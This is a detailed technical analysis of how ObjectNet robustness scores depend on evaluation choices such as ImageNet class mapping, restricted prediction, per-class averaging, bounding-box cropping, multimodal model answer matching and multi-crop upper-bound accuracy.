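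### Could the mapping explain the gap?

One experiment in the ObjectNet paper helps to answer this, although Barbu and colleagues ran it to see whether a little training would make the dataset easy. ObjectNet's licence forbids training on its images, but they made a one-time exception for this test. They retrained only ResNet-152's last layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into class scores.

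A layer trained on ObjectNet's labels learns which objects count as a "plate" or "chair" in that dataset, so it does not depend on the mapping to ImageNet. On the shared classes, accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight training images per class and to 45% with 16. With 64 images per class, which used half of the dataset, it reached 50%, still about 20 points below the network's clean accuracy on those classes.

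The 21-point improvement doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost to the mapping, because retraining also let the network adjust to ObjectNet's rooms and poses, and a new last layer trained on 64 images per class might perform poorly for reasons unrelated to robustness. But the experiment makes it unlikely that bad matches between class names explain the whole gap.

### Answers outside the mapping

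Suppose a worker has photographed a hammer lying on a bed, and the classifier's highest logit is for "quilt", an ImageNet class that is not among the 125 in the mapping. This answer is wrong under 1,000-way prediction, but under restricted prediction the classifier is scored as correct if "hammer" has the highest logit among the 125. As on ImageNet-A, restriction can keep either a harmless answer like "notebook computer" or a real mistake like "quilt" from counting as an error. It can't lower accuracy as long as every accepted answer stays available.

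Evaluators have used both rules on ObjectNet:

- **All 1,000 classes.** An early notebook in Borji's collection ranks all 1,000 logits and checks the top answers against the mapping, so "quilt" is wrong.
- **Shared classes only.** Taori and colleagues state in an appendix that they took predictions only over the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. They describe their ImageNet-A evaluation in the same words, which confirms the restricted prediction that their 0.5% chance level implies.

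The rule behind the original 40 to 45 points is harder to establish. Barbu and colleagues write that they tested the networks on the 113 overlapping classes, which specifies the images but not the permitted answers. In their figure, accuracy on clean images is slightly lower for the shared classes than for all 1,000. If they had restricted the answers on those images, it would probably have been higher, since the networks would have had only about an eighth as many answers to choose from. This suggests that the clean baseline used 1,000-way prediction, though the shared classes might be hard enough to cancel out the benefit of a shorter list.

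The ObjectNet team later ran a competition, the ObjectNet Challenge. Its instructions, *Creating your Docker image from the PyTorch template*, include a script that converts ImageNet class numbers into ObjectNet's by default, but they do not explain how the script handles a prediction such as "quilt", which has no ObjectNet number. Entrants can switch off the conversion, which suits a model that already outputs ObjectNet's numbers. If they did this with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, they would be comparing two unrelated sets of numbers.

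When an ObjectNet class matches several ImageNet classes, the evaluator must also choose how to combine their scores. Suppose a classifier gives "park bench" a probability of 25% and each of the three kinds of chair 15%. The single highest score gives a bench as the answer, but if the evaluator first adds up the probabilities for each ObjectNet class, "Chair" wins with 45%. Max-pooling, which takes the highest score within each group, gives the same top-1 answer as the single highest score. It can still change top-5 accuracy, because the three kinds of chair then take up one of the five places instead of three.

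The way the code compares names can also affect the results. Borji's notebook stores the accepted names as one piece of text and checks whether the predicted name appears anywhere inside it. A prediction of "cup" therefore counts as correct for a measuring cup, and "plate" for a plate rack. An exact comparison would reject both.

Scoring the clean images with ImageNet's own labels and the ObjectNet images with the mapping makes the gap look smaller, because the clean images are scored more strictly. For example, calling a rocking chair a folding chair is an error under ImageNet's labels, but ObjectNet's mapping accepts any of the three kinds of chair for any chair. Converting the clean labels into ObjectNet classes before scoring removes this mismatch.

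### Averaging over images or over classes

The shared classes vary in size from 55 images to 284, so in an average over images the largest class counts about five times as much as the smallest. For a class *k* with *n<sub>k</sub>* images and accuracy *a<sub>k</sub>*, this average differs from an average over classes by

$$\text{acc}_{\text{images}} - \text{acc}_{\text{classes}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_k, a_k)}{\bar{n}}$$

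where $\bar{n}$ is the average class size and Cov is the covariance between size and accuracy across classes. Averaging over images gives a higher score if the classifier does better on the larger classes, and a lower one if it does worse. If size and accuracy are unrelated, the choice makes no difference.

Borji's notebook lists AlexNet's top-1 accuracy and the number of images for 26 classes, from an unfinished run on images cropped to the object. The notebook's average over classes is 14.0%, while averaging over the 4,824 images gives 14.9%. More than half of the difference comes from the class "Dishrag or hand towel", which had only three images in this run. AlexNet got all three wrong, and that 0% counted as much in the class average as its accuracy on 265 images of buckets. Without this class, the average over classes is 14.6%.

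Every complete ObjectNet class has more than three images. A difference of less than a point is small next to a gap of 40 points, but it could still change the order of two models with similar scores.

The choice also affects the clean baseline. The matched baseline for ObjectNet has 6,250 validation images, 50 per ImageNet class. Because "Chair" covers three ImageNet classes, chairs supply 150 of these images, while bananas supply 50. An average over images therefore gives chairs three times the weight of bananas in the clean baseline, whatever their weight in ObjectNet.

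### The red border

The red border around ObjectNet's images is two pixels wide in the files, although Barbu and colleagues' paper and the licence both give its width as one. The dataset card for a copy on Hugging Face notes the discrepancy and instructs users to remove both pixels. Taori and colleagues, who used an early version of the dataset, cut two pixels from each side, as its creators had instructed.

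An evaluator who follows the paper and crops one pixel leaves a thin red frame around every ObjectNet image and none around the clean images. The frame is easy to avoid, though it probably has little effect once a large photograph is shrunk, and a centre crop usually removes at least part of it.

### Models that choose among names

The mapping exists because an ordinary ImageNet classifier has 1,000 fixed outputs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model without this limitation, trained on images paired with text from the web. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short written description of each class and picking the closest match, so the evaluator can change the classes by changing the descriptions, without retraining the model.

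This allowed Radford and colleagues to compare two ways of scoring the same model. The first was to build a classifier from descriptions of ImageNet's classes and convert its predictions to the test set's classes, pooling several ImageNet classes where necessary, as an ordinary classifier requires. The second was to build a new classifier for each test set from that set's own class names.

Using each dataset's own class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness across seven distribution-shift datasets by 5 points. Most of the gain came from a few datasets whose classes match ImageNet's poorly. For example, YouTube-BB, a dataset of video frames, has a class "person". ImageNet-1k has no such class, so the conversion pools "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver", which makes a person who is none of these hard to classify correctly.

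Accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 2.3 points. Radford and colleagues were surprised that it rose at all, since the dataset's creators had chosen the shared classes to overlap closely with ImageNet's. Entries like "Pop can" and "Chair" help explain the improvement. Because the average covers seven datasets, ObjectNet's gain accounts for only about 0.3 points of the 5-point average gain.

The result gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy one model loses because of the mapping. A conventional classifier may lose more or less. CLIP was presumably trained on many captions that mention chairs in general, so the new name matched a category it had already learned, whereas an ImageNet network has no general chair category to switch to.

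When comparing models, the 2.3 points should not count as evidence of robustness, because they come from the procedure. An effect of that size explains little of the difference that Radford and colleagues found between CLIP, which scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, and a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy, which scored 32.6%. This holds whichever names CLIP used. A careful evaluator would still use ObjectNet's names for the clean images of the shared classes too, since otherwise only the ObjectNet score benefits.

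### Models that answer in words

Multimodal language models, which accept images and reply in text, can return anything from "chair" to a full sentence. The evaluator has to turn that reply into a class. Kisel and colleagues compared several ways of doing so on 31,250 ImageNet validation images from 625 classes. They didn't use ObjectNet, so their results concern the scoring method and don't measure a robustness gap.

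In one setup, Kisel and colleagues gave the model the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and told it to choose one. Models sometimes gave an answer that was not on the list, such as "seagull". The researchers first counted these answers as wrong, then tried replacing each one with the class name closest to it in meaning. To find the closest name, they used a text encoder, a model that turns words into lists of numbers that a program can compare. In the open setup, they gave the model no list, only a few examples of how specific to be, and used the text encoder to match every answer to a class.

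The table gives top-1 accuracy with ImageNet's original labels.

| Model | Answers not on the list | List given, other answers wrong | List given, other answers matched | Open answers, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

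LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL scored higher when answering freely than when given a list, while InternVL3.5 and GPT-4o scored lower. The ranking also changes. InternVL3.5 is far ahead of LLaVA-OneVision when both get the list, but slightly behind when both answer freely. If a comparison uses only one setup, readers could therefore mistake a difference in following instructions for a difference in recognising objects.

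LLaVA-OneVision scored low with the list partly because more than a quarter of its answers were not on it. About a third of those answers counted as correct once Kisel and colleagues matched them to the nearest class. Earlier studies had found that models score lower when they answer freely than when they choose from a given list. Kisel and colleagues attribute this to those studies' cruder matching, which looked for the class name inside the model's reply and so missed synonyms.

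Counting answers outside the list as wrong resembles 1,000-way prediction on ObjectNet, where a prediction of "quilt" gets no credit. The evaluator can also mimic restricted prediction by forcing a language model to produce only names on the list. Kisel and colleagues note that the published method for this takes 1,000 times as long for 1,000 classes. Matching each answer to the nearest name is much faster, but it adds a source of error because the text encoder may choose the wrong class for a sensible answer.

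A shorter list of classes makes the task easier here as well. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o scored 74.7% when it chose from all 1,000 classes and 99.6% when it chose from four, the right one and three random wrong ones. When Kisel and colleagues kept four options but picked wrong classes that a strong image classifier often confuses with the right one, the score fell to 90.7%.

Anyone testing a language model on ObjectNet would have to decide whether to offer it 113 class names, 313 or none. Using all 313 would bring back the 200 classes that ImageNet classifiers can't be tested on, but would also make the test harder. In Barbu and colleagues' retraining experiment, ResNet-152 reached 50% on the shared classes with 64 training images per class, and 31% when the test included all 313. Part of that difference arises because the network was unfamiliar with the extra classes, which may not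 be a problem for a language model. Even so, a score on 313 classes should not be compared directly with an ImageNet classifier's score on 113.

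## Cropping ObjectNet images to the labelled object

Even with an agreed class mapping, a classifier can be marked wrong for naming another object in an ObjectNet image. If a worker was asked to photograph a hammer and placed it on a bed, a classifier that answers "quilt" may have recognised the quilt correctly, but the evaluator marks the answer wrong because the label is "hammer".

Borji suspected that clutter of this kind inflated ObjectNet's drop of 40 to 45 points. He drew a box around the labelled object in each image and gave classifiers only the part inside the box. In his tests, accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points, though he did not conclude that clutter explains most of the original drop. When another team used the same boxes, accuracy rose by only 4 to 7 points.

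### Recognition and detection

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that the original study conflated object recognition, which means naming the object in a picture, with object detection, which means drawing a box around each object in a scene and naming it. Barbu and colleagues call their networks "object detectors", but the networks only do recognition, because they rank classes for the whole picture and give no locations.

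ImageNet photographs often show one object up close, while detection datasets show scenes with many objects, some of them small. Borji thought ObjectNet's photographs were more like detection scenes. An evaluator should therefore either give the classifier one object at a time or test detectors and score them as detectors.

Borji accepted that top-5 scoring partly accounts for clutter, but pointed out that a scene can vary in far more ways than a single object, which makes scenes harder to learn however many guesses the classifier gets.

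He wrote that ObjectNet images appear to contain more objects than ImageNet's, but he did not measure this because the dataset has no labels for the other objects in its images. Barbu and colleagues described their objects as "largely centered and unoccluded", which they considered one way ObjectNet is easier than ImageNet. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a hammer in the middle of a bed is centred and in full view but still surrounded by bedding.

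Some ImageNet images are cluttered too. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images and drew boxes around the objects they found, creating ReImageNet. A third of the images have more than one valid label. That share includes some images of a single object with two valid names, such as a wall clock that is also an analog clock, but it doesn't account for objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Earlier, less exhaustive relabelling projects put the share between 11% and 22%.

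### The boxes and the networks

Borji annotated all 18,574 ObjectNet images in the classes shared with ImageNet, drawing one box per image around the labelled object. If an image showed several objects of that class, he tried to fit them all into the box. A box around the chairs at a dining table also contains the table, so not every crop shows an isolated object.

He tested six networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152, Inception-v3 and MNASNet. AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 also appear in the original ObjectNet figure, so he could lay his results for those three over the published ones. (The preprint names GoogLeNet in place of ResNet-152 as one of the shared networks, but the original figure has no GoogLeNet.)

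An early notebook in *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* prepares the crops by cutting out the box and resizing it to 224 by 224 pixels whatever its shape, so a long, thin box around a ruler is stretched into a square. In the notebook's unfinished run, AlexNet still recognised 23.0% of the rulers, well above its average of 14.0%.

### Two comparisons with different answers

Borji's box scores were 20 to 30 percentage points higher than the scores he got by running the same six networks on the whole photographs with his own code, but only 10 to 15 points higher than the full-image scores that Barbu and colleagues had published. He writes both gains with a percent sign, but his arithmetic shows that he means percentage points. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), the conference version of his study, has the same two results.

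The results differ because Borji's full-image scores were lower than the published ones. Let *b* be a network's accuracy on the boxes, *f* its accuracy on full images with Borji's code, and *p* its published accuracy on full images. Then

$$\underbrace{b - f}_{20 \text{ to } 30} = \underbrace{(b - p)}_{10 \text{ to } 15} + (p - f)$$

The last term is the amount by which Borji's full-image scores fall short of those Barbu and colleagues reported, which is unrelated to cropping. It is about 12 points if both gains lie in the middle of their ranges. About half of the improvement Borji measured with his own code therefore only brought the networks back up to the scores that Barbu and colleagues had already reported.

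Borji could not find the cause, because the ObjectNet team had not released its code. He suggested that the team might have normalised the images differently (normalisation rescales the pixel values before the network receives them) or used test-time augmentation, which combines a network's predictions for several altered copies of an image. His notebook contains disabled lines for a different normalisation and for a centre crop, so he seems to have tried more than one setting.

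Comparing full and cropped images within one set of code is normally better than comparing results across different code, because only the crop changes. But cropping helps more if the code handles full images badly. If resizing leaves the hammer only a few dozen pixels long, for example, cropping before resizing would recover much of the lost detail. Code that had kept the detail would gain less from the crop. The 20 to 30 points may therefore be a fair measure of the effect of boxes in Borji's set-up without being a reliable estimate of their effect in others.

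The same caution applies to Borji's best-known example, bananas. Cropping to the boxes raised accuracy on them by more than 43 points, from 26.88% to 70.3%, and made them the second-easiest class. Safety pins were the easiest class for nearly all of his networks, with or without boxes. Borji found that the pin photographs usually show a single pin in somebody's hand. This fits his view that clutter is what lowers accuracy, although the pins' very distinctive shape may also help.

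### How much of the gap is left

Borji concluded that cropping would not close the gap. He estimated that even in the best case, with boxes adding 30 points to the published scores, at least 15 points would still separate ObjectNet from ImageNet. That estimate assumes an original drop of 45 points. If the drop was 40 points, the remaining gap would be 10.

The "at least 15" is thus a hypothetical minimum. He measured gains of 10 to 15 points over the published scores. Subtracting those from the drop of 40 to 45 points leaves a gap of 25 to 35 points, which is much larger than 15.

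Later summaries make the misreading easy. In a 2022 paper on object detection, Borji mentions the original drop and the improvement of 20 to 30 points but leaves out the smaller comparison. Taori and colleagues were more careful about the size of the effect, noting that a substantial drop remains after Borji's corrections. However, they describe his concerns as being about label quality, which is a separate issue from cropping.

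### The same boxes in another laboratory

The best check on Borji's result is *Big Transfer (BiT)*, by Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2019). They trained large ResNets on three collections of images: BiT-S on ImageNet-1k, BiT-M on the full ImageNet, and BiT-L on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images with noisy labels. They then adapted the networks to ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested them on the 113 classes it shares with ObjectNet, first using a large central crop of each photograph and then cropping to Borji's boxes.

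The table gives top-1 accuracy for the largest network of each kind. Its last two columns give accuracy on all of ImageNet's classes minus the ObjectNet scores. These gaps would probably be a few points smaller if the ImageNet accuracy covered only the classes shared with ObjectNet.

| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet, full image | ObjectNet, box | Gap, full image | Gap, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
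| BiT-S | 81.3% | 36.0% | 41.6% | 45.3 points | 39.7 points |
| BiT-M | 85.4% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 38.4 points | 32.6 points |
| BiT-L | 87.5% | 58.7% | 63.8% | 28.8 points | 23.7 points |

Kolesnikov and colleagues tested five sizes of network with each training set. Cropping to the boxes improved top-1 accuracy by 4.3 to 6.9 points in 14 of these 15 cases. In the other case, a medium-sized BiT-L network appears to lose 5.5 points. This is almost certainly a misprint, because its full-image top-1 and top-5 scores are identical to those of a larger network two rows down in the table.

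The paper calls the improvement "solid", and it is consistent, but it is much smaller than the effect of the training data. Replacing BiT-S with BiT-L raises full-image accuracy by 22.7 points, about four times the gain from cropping.

Borji found a much larger gain from cropping because the two studies differ on full-image accuracy, though they roughly agree on accuracy with the boxes. HyperAI's leaderboard *Image Classification On Objectnet Bounding* lists his ResNet-152 at 61.5% top-5 accuracy on the boxes and BiT-S at 64.4%. On the full images, BiT-S reaches 57.0%. If boxes added 20 to 30 points to the top-5 accuracy of Borji's ResNet-152, it must have scored between 31.5% and 41.5% without them. BiT-S's lead of about three points on ImageNet is too small to explain a difference of 15 points or more on the full images.

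Resolution may be part of the explanation. Kolesnikov and colleagues gave their networks full images 480 pixels square, while the networks Borji used normally take images 224 pixels square. A hammer that spans a quarter of the picture's width covers 120 pixels at the larger size and 56 at the smaller, so cropping had less detail to restore in the test by Kolesnikov and colleagues.

For networks trained only on ImageNet, then, about 5 points is a better estimate of the benefit of cropping than 20 to 30. Subtracting the BiT-S gains of 4.3 to 5.6 points from the original drop would leave roughly 34 to 41 points. This assumes that AlexNet and the other networks in the original study would have gained as much as BiT-S, but older networks that capture less detail might well gain more.

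Boxes raised top-5 accuracy by 5.1 to 8.5 points, usually more than they raised top-1 accuracy. This suggests that in many full images the networks had not recognised the labelled object at all. If their main trouble had been naming the quilt before the hammer, "hammer" would often have been among their five guesses already, and the box should have mattered less under top-5 scoring. The larger gain does not prove this, because the two measures start from different levels and have different room to improve.

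### What the person drawing the box contributes

A person who knew the correct label drew each box. In a photo of a hammer on a bed, that person has already picked out the hammer, and cropping removes most of the bedding and makes the hammer fill the frame. A phone app that identifies objects has no hand-drawn box to work from. Box accuracy therefore measures how well a network names an object after someone has found it, which is narrower than recognizing the object in a room.

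Finding the object is itself hard. In *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, Borji (2022) tested two detectors, EfficientDet and DetectoRS, on 5,875 ObjectNet images from 29 classes. Both were trained on COCO, a widely used detection dataset of everyday scenes. He scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector places and labels its boxes correctly.

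EfficientDet's score fell from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9 on ObjectNet, and DetectoRS's fell from 49.1 to 20.3. Badly placed boxes do not seem to be the main reason. When Borji required only a loose overlap with the true box, both detectors scored higher on both datasets, but EfficientDet's score still dropped by about 29 points and DetectoRS's by about 30.

These scores probably exaggerate the difficulty. Borji labelled one object per image, so correctly detecting a cup next to the labelled chair can count as a false positive. A detector that boxed four chairs separately would also score badly if he had drawn one box around all of them. Some classes are matched loosely, such as ObjectNet's coffee tables with COCO's dining tables. Average precision is also a different measure from accuracy, so a fall of 27 to 29 points can't be compared directly with the gap for classifiers.

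A smaller experiment in *Contemplating real-world object classification* addresses another weakness of the box test, which is that the networks were trained on whole photographs, so tight crops were slightly unfamiliar. Borji took 100 COCO images from each of ten classes and fine-tuned three copies of a small ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, one on full images, one on box crops, and one on objects cut out along their outlines and placed on a dark background. For each copy, he used 70 images per class for training and the other 30, prepared in the same way, for testing.

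Accuracy was 66.9% with full images, 78% with boxes and 80.3% with cut-outs, so full images remained harder even for a network trained on them. With only 700 training images, though, the network had little chance to learn which object to label in a busy scene. The difference between boxes and cut-outs is about seven of the 300 test images, too few to show that the background left inside a box lowers accuracy. Borji wrote in his slides for *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* that the results need checking on a larger scale and that the role of context "is still not clear".

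### Cropping ImageNet as well

Both Borji and the Google team cropped the ObjectNet images and compared the results with accuracy on uncropped ImageNet images. Only one of the two test runs got the benefit of somebody finding the object. If *B* is the number of points that cropping adds to a classifier's accuracy on a dataset, then cropping both datasets would give

$$\text{gap}_{\text{cropped}} = \text{gap}_{\text{full}} - (B_{\text{ObjectNet}} - B_{\text{ImageNet}})$$

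Cropping only ObjectNet means assuming that ImageNet's *B* is zero. It could be positive, because a third of ImageNet's validation images have several valid labels and a box would show which object to name. It could also be negative, because the surroundings in ImageNet photographs are often informative. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of white cream on skin, either of which could be labelled body paint or sunscreen if the surroundings were removed. The crowd in one suggests a festival, so the cream is probably body paint, and the beach in the other suggests sunscreen.

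ObjectNet randomised the rooms in its photos so that the surroundings would not help identify the object. Cropping to the object might therefore raise accuracy on ObjectNet by removing distracting background, but lower it on ImageNet, where the background can help identify the object.

Volkov and colleagues cropped images to each of the 96,051 boxes they had drawn for ReImageNet and tested eight models on the crops. The boxes cover 33% of the image on average. Accuracy was 5.6 to 11.0 points lower than on the full images when they used only the largest box in each image, and 15.7 to 33.5 points lower when they counted every box. Combining the largest-box results with the BiT results on ObjectNet would at first suggest that cropping both datasets shrinks the gap by 10 to 18 points.

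But the subtraction is not valid, because cropping also changes the scoring. Volkov and colleagues accept any valid label for a full image, but only the labels of the object inside for a crop. If a photograph shows a desk and a computer mouse, either name counts as correct for the full image, but only "desk" counts for a crop of the desk. Crops would therefore score lower on average even if removing the surroundings had no effect.

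Other results in the same paper make a fairer comparison possible. Volkov and colleagues report accuracy on the 31,448 images with one label, and also report how often each model names the largest object in the 16,666 images with several. Weighting these two figures by the number of images gives the accuracy on full images when only the largest object counts. For EVA-02, the strongest model they tested, this is

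$$\frac{31{,}448 \times 91.52 + 16{,}666 \times 58.80}{48{,}114} \approx 80.2\%$$

Its accuracy on crops of the largest object is almost the same, at 80.6%. The table also shows this calculation for four other models, including Gemma 4, a multimodal language model from Google, and SigLIP2-g, which, like CLIP, matches images to text.

| Model | Full image, any valid label | Full image, largest object only (calculated) | Crop of largest object |
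|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 65.8% | 69.8% |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.0% | 78.5% | 82.2% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| EffNet-L2 | 90.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 80.2% | 80.6% |

When the scoring rules match, cropping to the largest object raises accuracy by 0 to 4 points for all eight models. The reported losses of 5.6 to 11.0 points come from the stricter scoring. These figures are approximate because the paper's tables may differ slightly in which images they include and how they treat a box with two labels.

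If ImageNet's *B* is between 0 and 4 points and ObjectNet's is between 4 and 7, cropping both datasets would narrow the gap by a few points at most, and perhaps hardly at all. This is only a guess, because the ObjectNet figures come from BiT networks and the ImageNet figures from other models. The boxes also follow different rules. Borji's always contain the labelled object, while the ImageNet boxes contain the largest object, which may not be the one the original label names.

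The 33.5-point figure is even less comparable to what Borji measured. It includes every object that the annotators boxed, even the wheels of a car, and a photograph with ten boxes counts ten times. A classifier that gives one answer per full image couldn't name all those objects. On full images with several labels, EVA-02 names the second-largest object 32.7% of the time and the fifth-largest 10.0%. ObjectNet, by contrast, has one box per image, around an object that somebody posed for the camera.

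Volkov and colleagues also discarded every box that overlapped another, leaving 38,628, and expanded the rest as far as possible without touching another box. These expanded crops cover 82% of the image on average, and accuracy on them was 6 to 20 points higher than on the full set of tight crops. The team takes this as confirmation that context helps. It may well help, but isolated objects are probably easier to recognise anyway, so part of the improvement may come from discarding the overlapping boxes.

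A direct test would not be difficult, because ImageNet's validation images already have bounding boxes for their original labels. Volkov and colleagues showed these boxes to their annotators as an aid. An evaluator could crop each ImageNet image of the shared classes to its labelled object, crop the ObjectNet images with Borji's boxes, and run the same networks on both sets with the same resizing and class mapping.

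### Does clutter belong in the test?

Knowing exactly how much clutter affects the score would not settle whether to remove it. Borji treated clutter as a confound, something that lowers the score but isn't what the test is meant to measure. The ObjectNet team's stated aims give him some support. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) quotes the team as wanting to test how well models "generalize to specific manipulations" rather than collect images that are "difficult for arbitrary reasons", and the number of other objects in the picture was not one of those manipulations.

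This matters most for explaining the drop, which is real whatever its cause. Barbu and colleagues attributed the drop of 40 to 45 points to their controls. If ObjectNet's photographs also contain more objects than ImageNet's, the controls account for less of it.

One reason to keep the clutter is that ObjectNet, according to its documentation, is meant to produce accuracies that predict what users will see in the real world, where objects appear among other objects, as on a kitchen counter. Clutter is also hard to separate from background, because a room consists largely of the objects in it. Cropping images to remove the clutter as a confound therefore also removes much of the dataset's control over background.

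There is also evidence that backgrounds mislead classifiers even when it is fairly clear which object to name. Kolesnikov and colleagues pasted 81 objects onto 41 unlikely backgrounds, making 3,321 pictures in which the object's longest side was 80% of the background's width. Networks trained only on ImageNet sometimes named objects that were not in the picture but would have suited the background. BiT-L tended to name the pasted object whatever the background. A robustness test ought to count it as an error when a classifier names an absent object because of the background.

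A model that answers "quilt" when there is a quilt on the bed is marked wrong only because the label is incomplete. Such answers can be very common. On ImageNet images with several labels, EVA-02 fails to name the largest object 41.2% of the time, but in nearly four fifths of those cases its answer is another valid label for the image. Cropping can change the answer to "hammer" whether the model first named a quilt that was there or a refrigerator that wasn't, so it can't separate the two kinds of error. Separating them would require labelling everything in ObjectNet's photographs, as Volkov and colleagues did for ImageNet.

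Borji proposed a task that would avoid some of this trouble, in which the model receives the whole scene and a box marking the object to name. The surroundings can still help or hurt the model's prediction. He compares this to human vision, in which people look at one object at a time while still taking in the scene around it. An ordinary ImageNet classifier cannot take a box as input, so the task would need a different kind of model.

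Mistaking a neighbouring object for the labelled one is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures on ObjectNet. The largest BiT-S network still misclassified 58.4% of the images after they were cropped to the labelled object, which removed most of the clutter. Some of those objects are hard for people to recognise too. Borji collected examples that he thought most viewers would struggle with, including a printer in dim light, a fan in motion and a shovel mostly hidden by the hand holding it.

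## Resizing, zooming and centre-cropping

An evaluator without hand-drawn boxes still has to crop each image. The usual code for ImageNet classifiers resizes the image until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224-by-224-pixel square. This suits ImageNet, where the object is usually large and near the middle, but works less well for tall phone photographs and small objects, where a different resizing method can change the score considerably.

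### What the standard crop removes

Let *r* be the image's longer side divided by its shorter side, *S* the length of the shorter side after resizing, and *c* the side of the square crop. The share of the picture that reaches the network is

$$\frac{c^2}{r\,S^2}$$

With the standard values, *S* = 256 and *c* = 224, the crop keeps 77% of a square image but only 43% of a tall 9:16 phone photograph, losing about a quarter of the photograph at the top and another quarter at the bottom. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the proportions of ObjectNet's photographs as 2:3 or 9:16, so a network receives roughly half of each picture.

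Small objects also lose detail. A mug one eighth as wide as the photograph becomes 32 pixels wide after resizing, whatever the camera's resolution. Doubling *S* to 512 and keeping the crop at 224 pixels (a centre zoom) makes the mug 64 pixels wide, but the crop then covers only 11% of a 9:16 photograph. The zoom helps if the mug is in the middle and removes it if it is near the edge. Enlarging the crop along with the image avoids that loss, but it takes more computation and some networks perform badly on large inputs.

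Objects also appear at different sizes in training and testing, because developers usually train on random crops of many sizes and shapes but test on a fixed centre crop (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020, *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*).

### The best of 324 crops

Taesiri and colleagues measured how much a classifier's prediction depends on the crop. They resized each image to 36 scales, with a shorter side of 10 to 1,024 pixels, and divided each resized version into a three-by-three grid. They then cut a 224-pixel square around the centre of each grid cell, padding it with black where it extended beyond the image. This gave 324 crops per image, which they ran through AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/32 and a large CLIP model.

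They counted an image as correct if the classifier got at least one crop right. If *ŷ<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is the classifier's answer for crop *t* of image *x*, this upper-bound accuracy is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{upper}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ \max_{1\le t\le N}\ \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_t(x)\in M(y)\big]$$

where the sum runs over the test set *S*, and *N* is the number of crops. Only somebody who knows the label can pick out the successful crop, so no classifier could achieve this accuracy by itself.

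With 324 crops, AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet rises from 56.16% to 90.03%. ViT-B/32 reaches 98.91% when labels from a later relabelling also count as correct. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have improved since 2012 largely by getting better at finding the right part of the image, rather than at describing what is there.

They also reported results for a selection of 36 crops. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy under these rules and under two others that do not use the label.

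| Rule | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet minus ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard crop | 75.75% | 0.21% | 35.39% | 36.18% | 39.6 points |
| Best of 36 crops | 94.46% | 55.68% | 61.42% | 69.60% | 24.9 points |
| Best of 324 crops | 96.78% | 66.68% | 68.84% | 76.83% | 20.0 points |
| Average over zoomed-in crops | 77.30% | 6.23% | 32.73% | 34.22% | 43.1 points |
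| Most confident zoomed-in crop | 73.24% | 16.11% | 33.58% | 34.56% | 38.7 points |

With the best of 36 crops, the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet falls from about 40 points to about 25. This drop does not by itself show that bad framing causes 15 of the 40 points.

### Why upper-bound accuracy exaggerates

Trying many crops raises the score even if none of them is good, because each crop is another chance to guess the right class. A program that ignored the picture and made 36 different random guesses would include the right answer 31.9% of the time on ObjectNet, which has 113 classes in this test, but 3.6% of the time on ImageNet, which has 1,000. With 324 guesses, it would reach 100% on ObjectNet and 32.4% on ImageNet. The procedure therefore favours ObjectNet by raising its chance accuracy more.

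Subtracting these percentages would not correct the scores, because a network's answers are not random guesses. But small chances add up for networks too. If each crop independently had a probability *p* of producing the right answer, the chance of at least one success in *n* crops would be

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For *p* = 2% and *n* = 36, this is 52%. Crops of the same photograph overlap, so their results are not independent and the real figure would be lower. Even so, an image can count as correct because the model was right by chance on one of dozens of crops.

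Taesiri and colleagues also fitted their selection of the 36 crops to the same test images on which they reported the score. For each network and dataset, they first took the crop setting that classified the most images correctly, then the one that classified the most of the remaining images correctly, and so on.

Another of their experiments shows how generous upper-bound accuracy is. They masked the main objects in ImageNet's images and tested the networks on what was left. ViT-B/32 scored 13.38% with the standard crop, using the relabelled answers, but its upper-bound accuracy was 45.23%. Better framing of the object can't explain this 32-point rise, because the object is missing, although backgrounds contain some real clues, such as water around a boat.

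With the standard crop, ResNet-50 misclassifies 24.25% of ImageNet images and 63.82% of ObjectNet images, so its accuracy has less room to rise on ImageNet. Choosing the best of 36 crops corrects a larger share of the errors on ImageNet (77%) than on ObjectNet (52%), even though ObjectNet's shorter list of classes makes lucky answers more likely.

The last two rows of the table are more realistic, because they combine the zoomed-in crops without using the label. Averaging the network's probabilities over the crops widens ResNet-50's gap by 3.5 points, and taking the most confident answer narrows it by 0.9. ViT-B/32 gains 3.0 points on ObjectNet from averaging, but it gains 3.6 on ImageNet, so its gap hardly changes. The crops come from all over the picture, so many may miss a small object in the middle.

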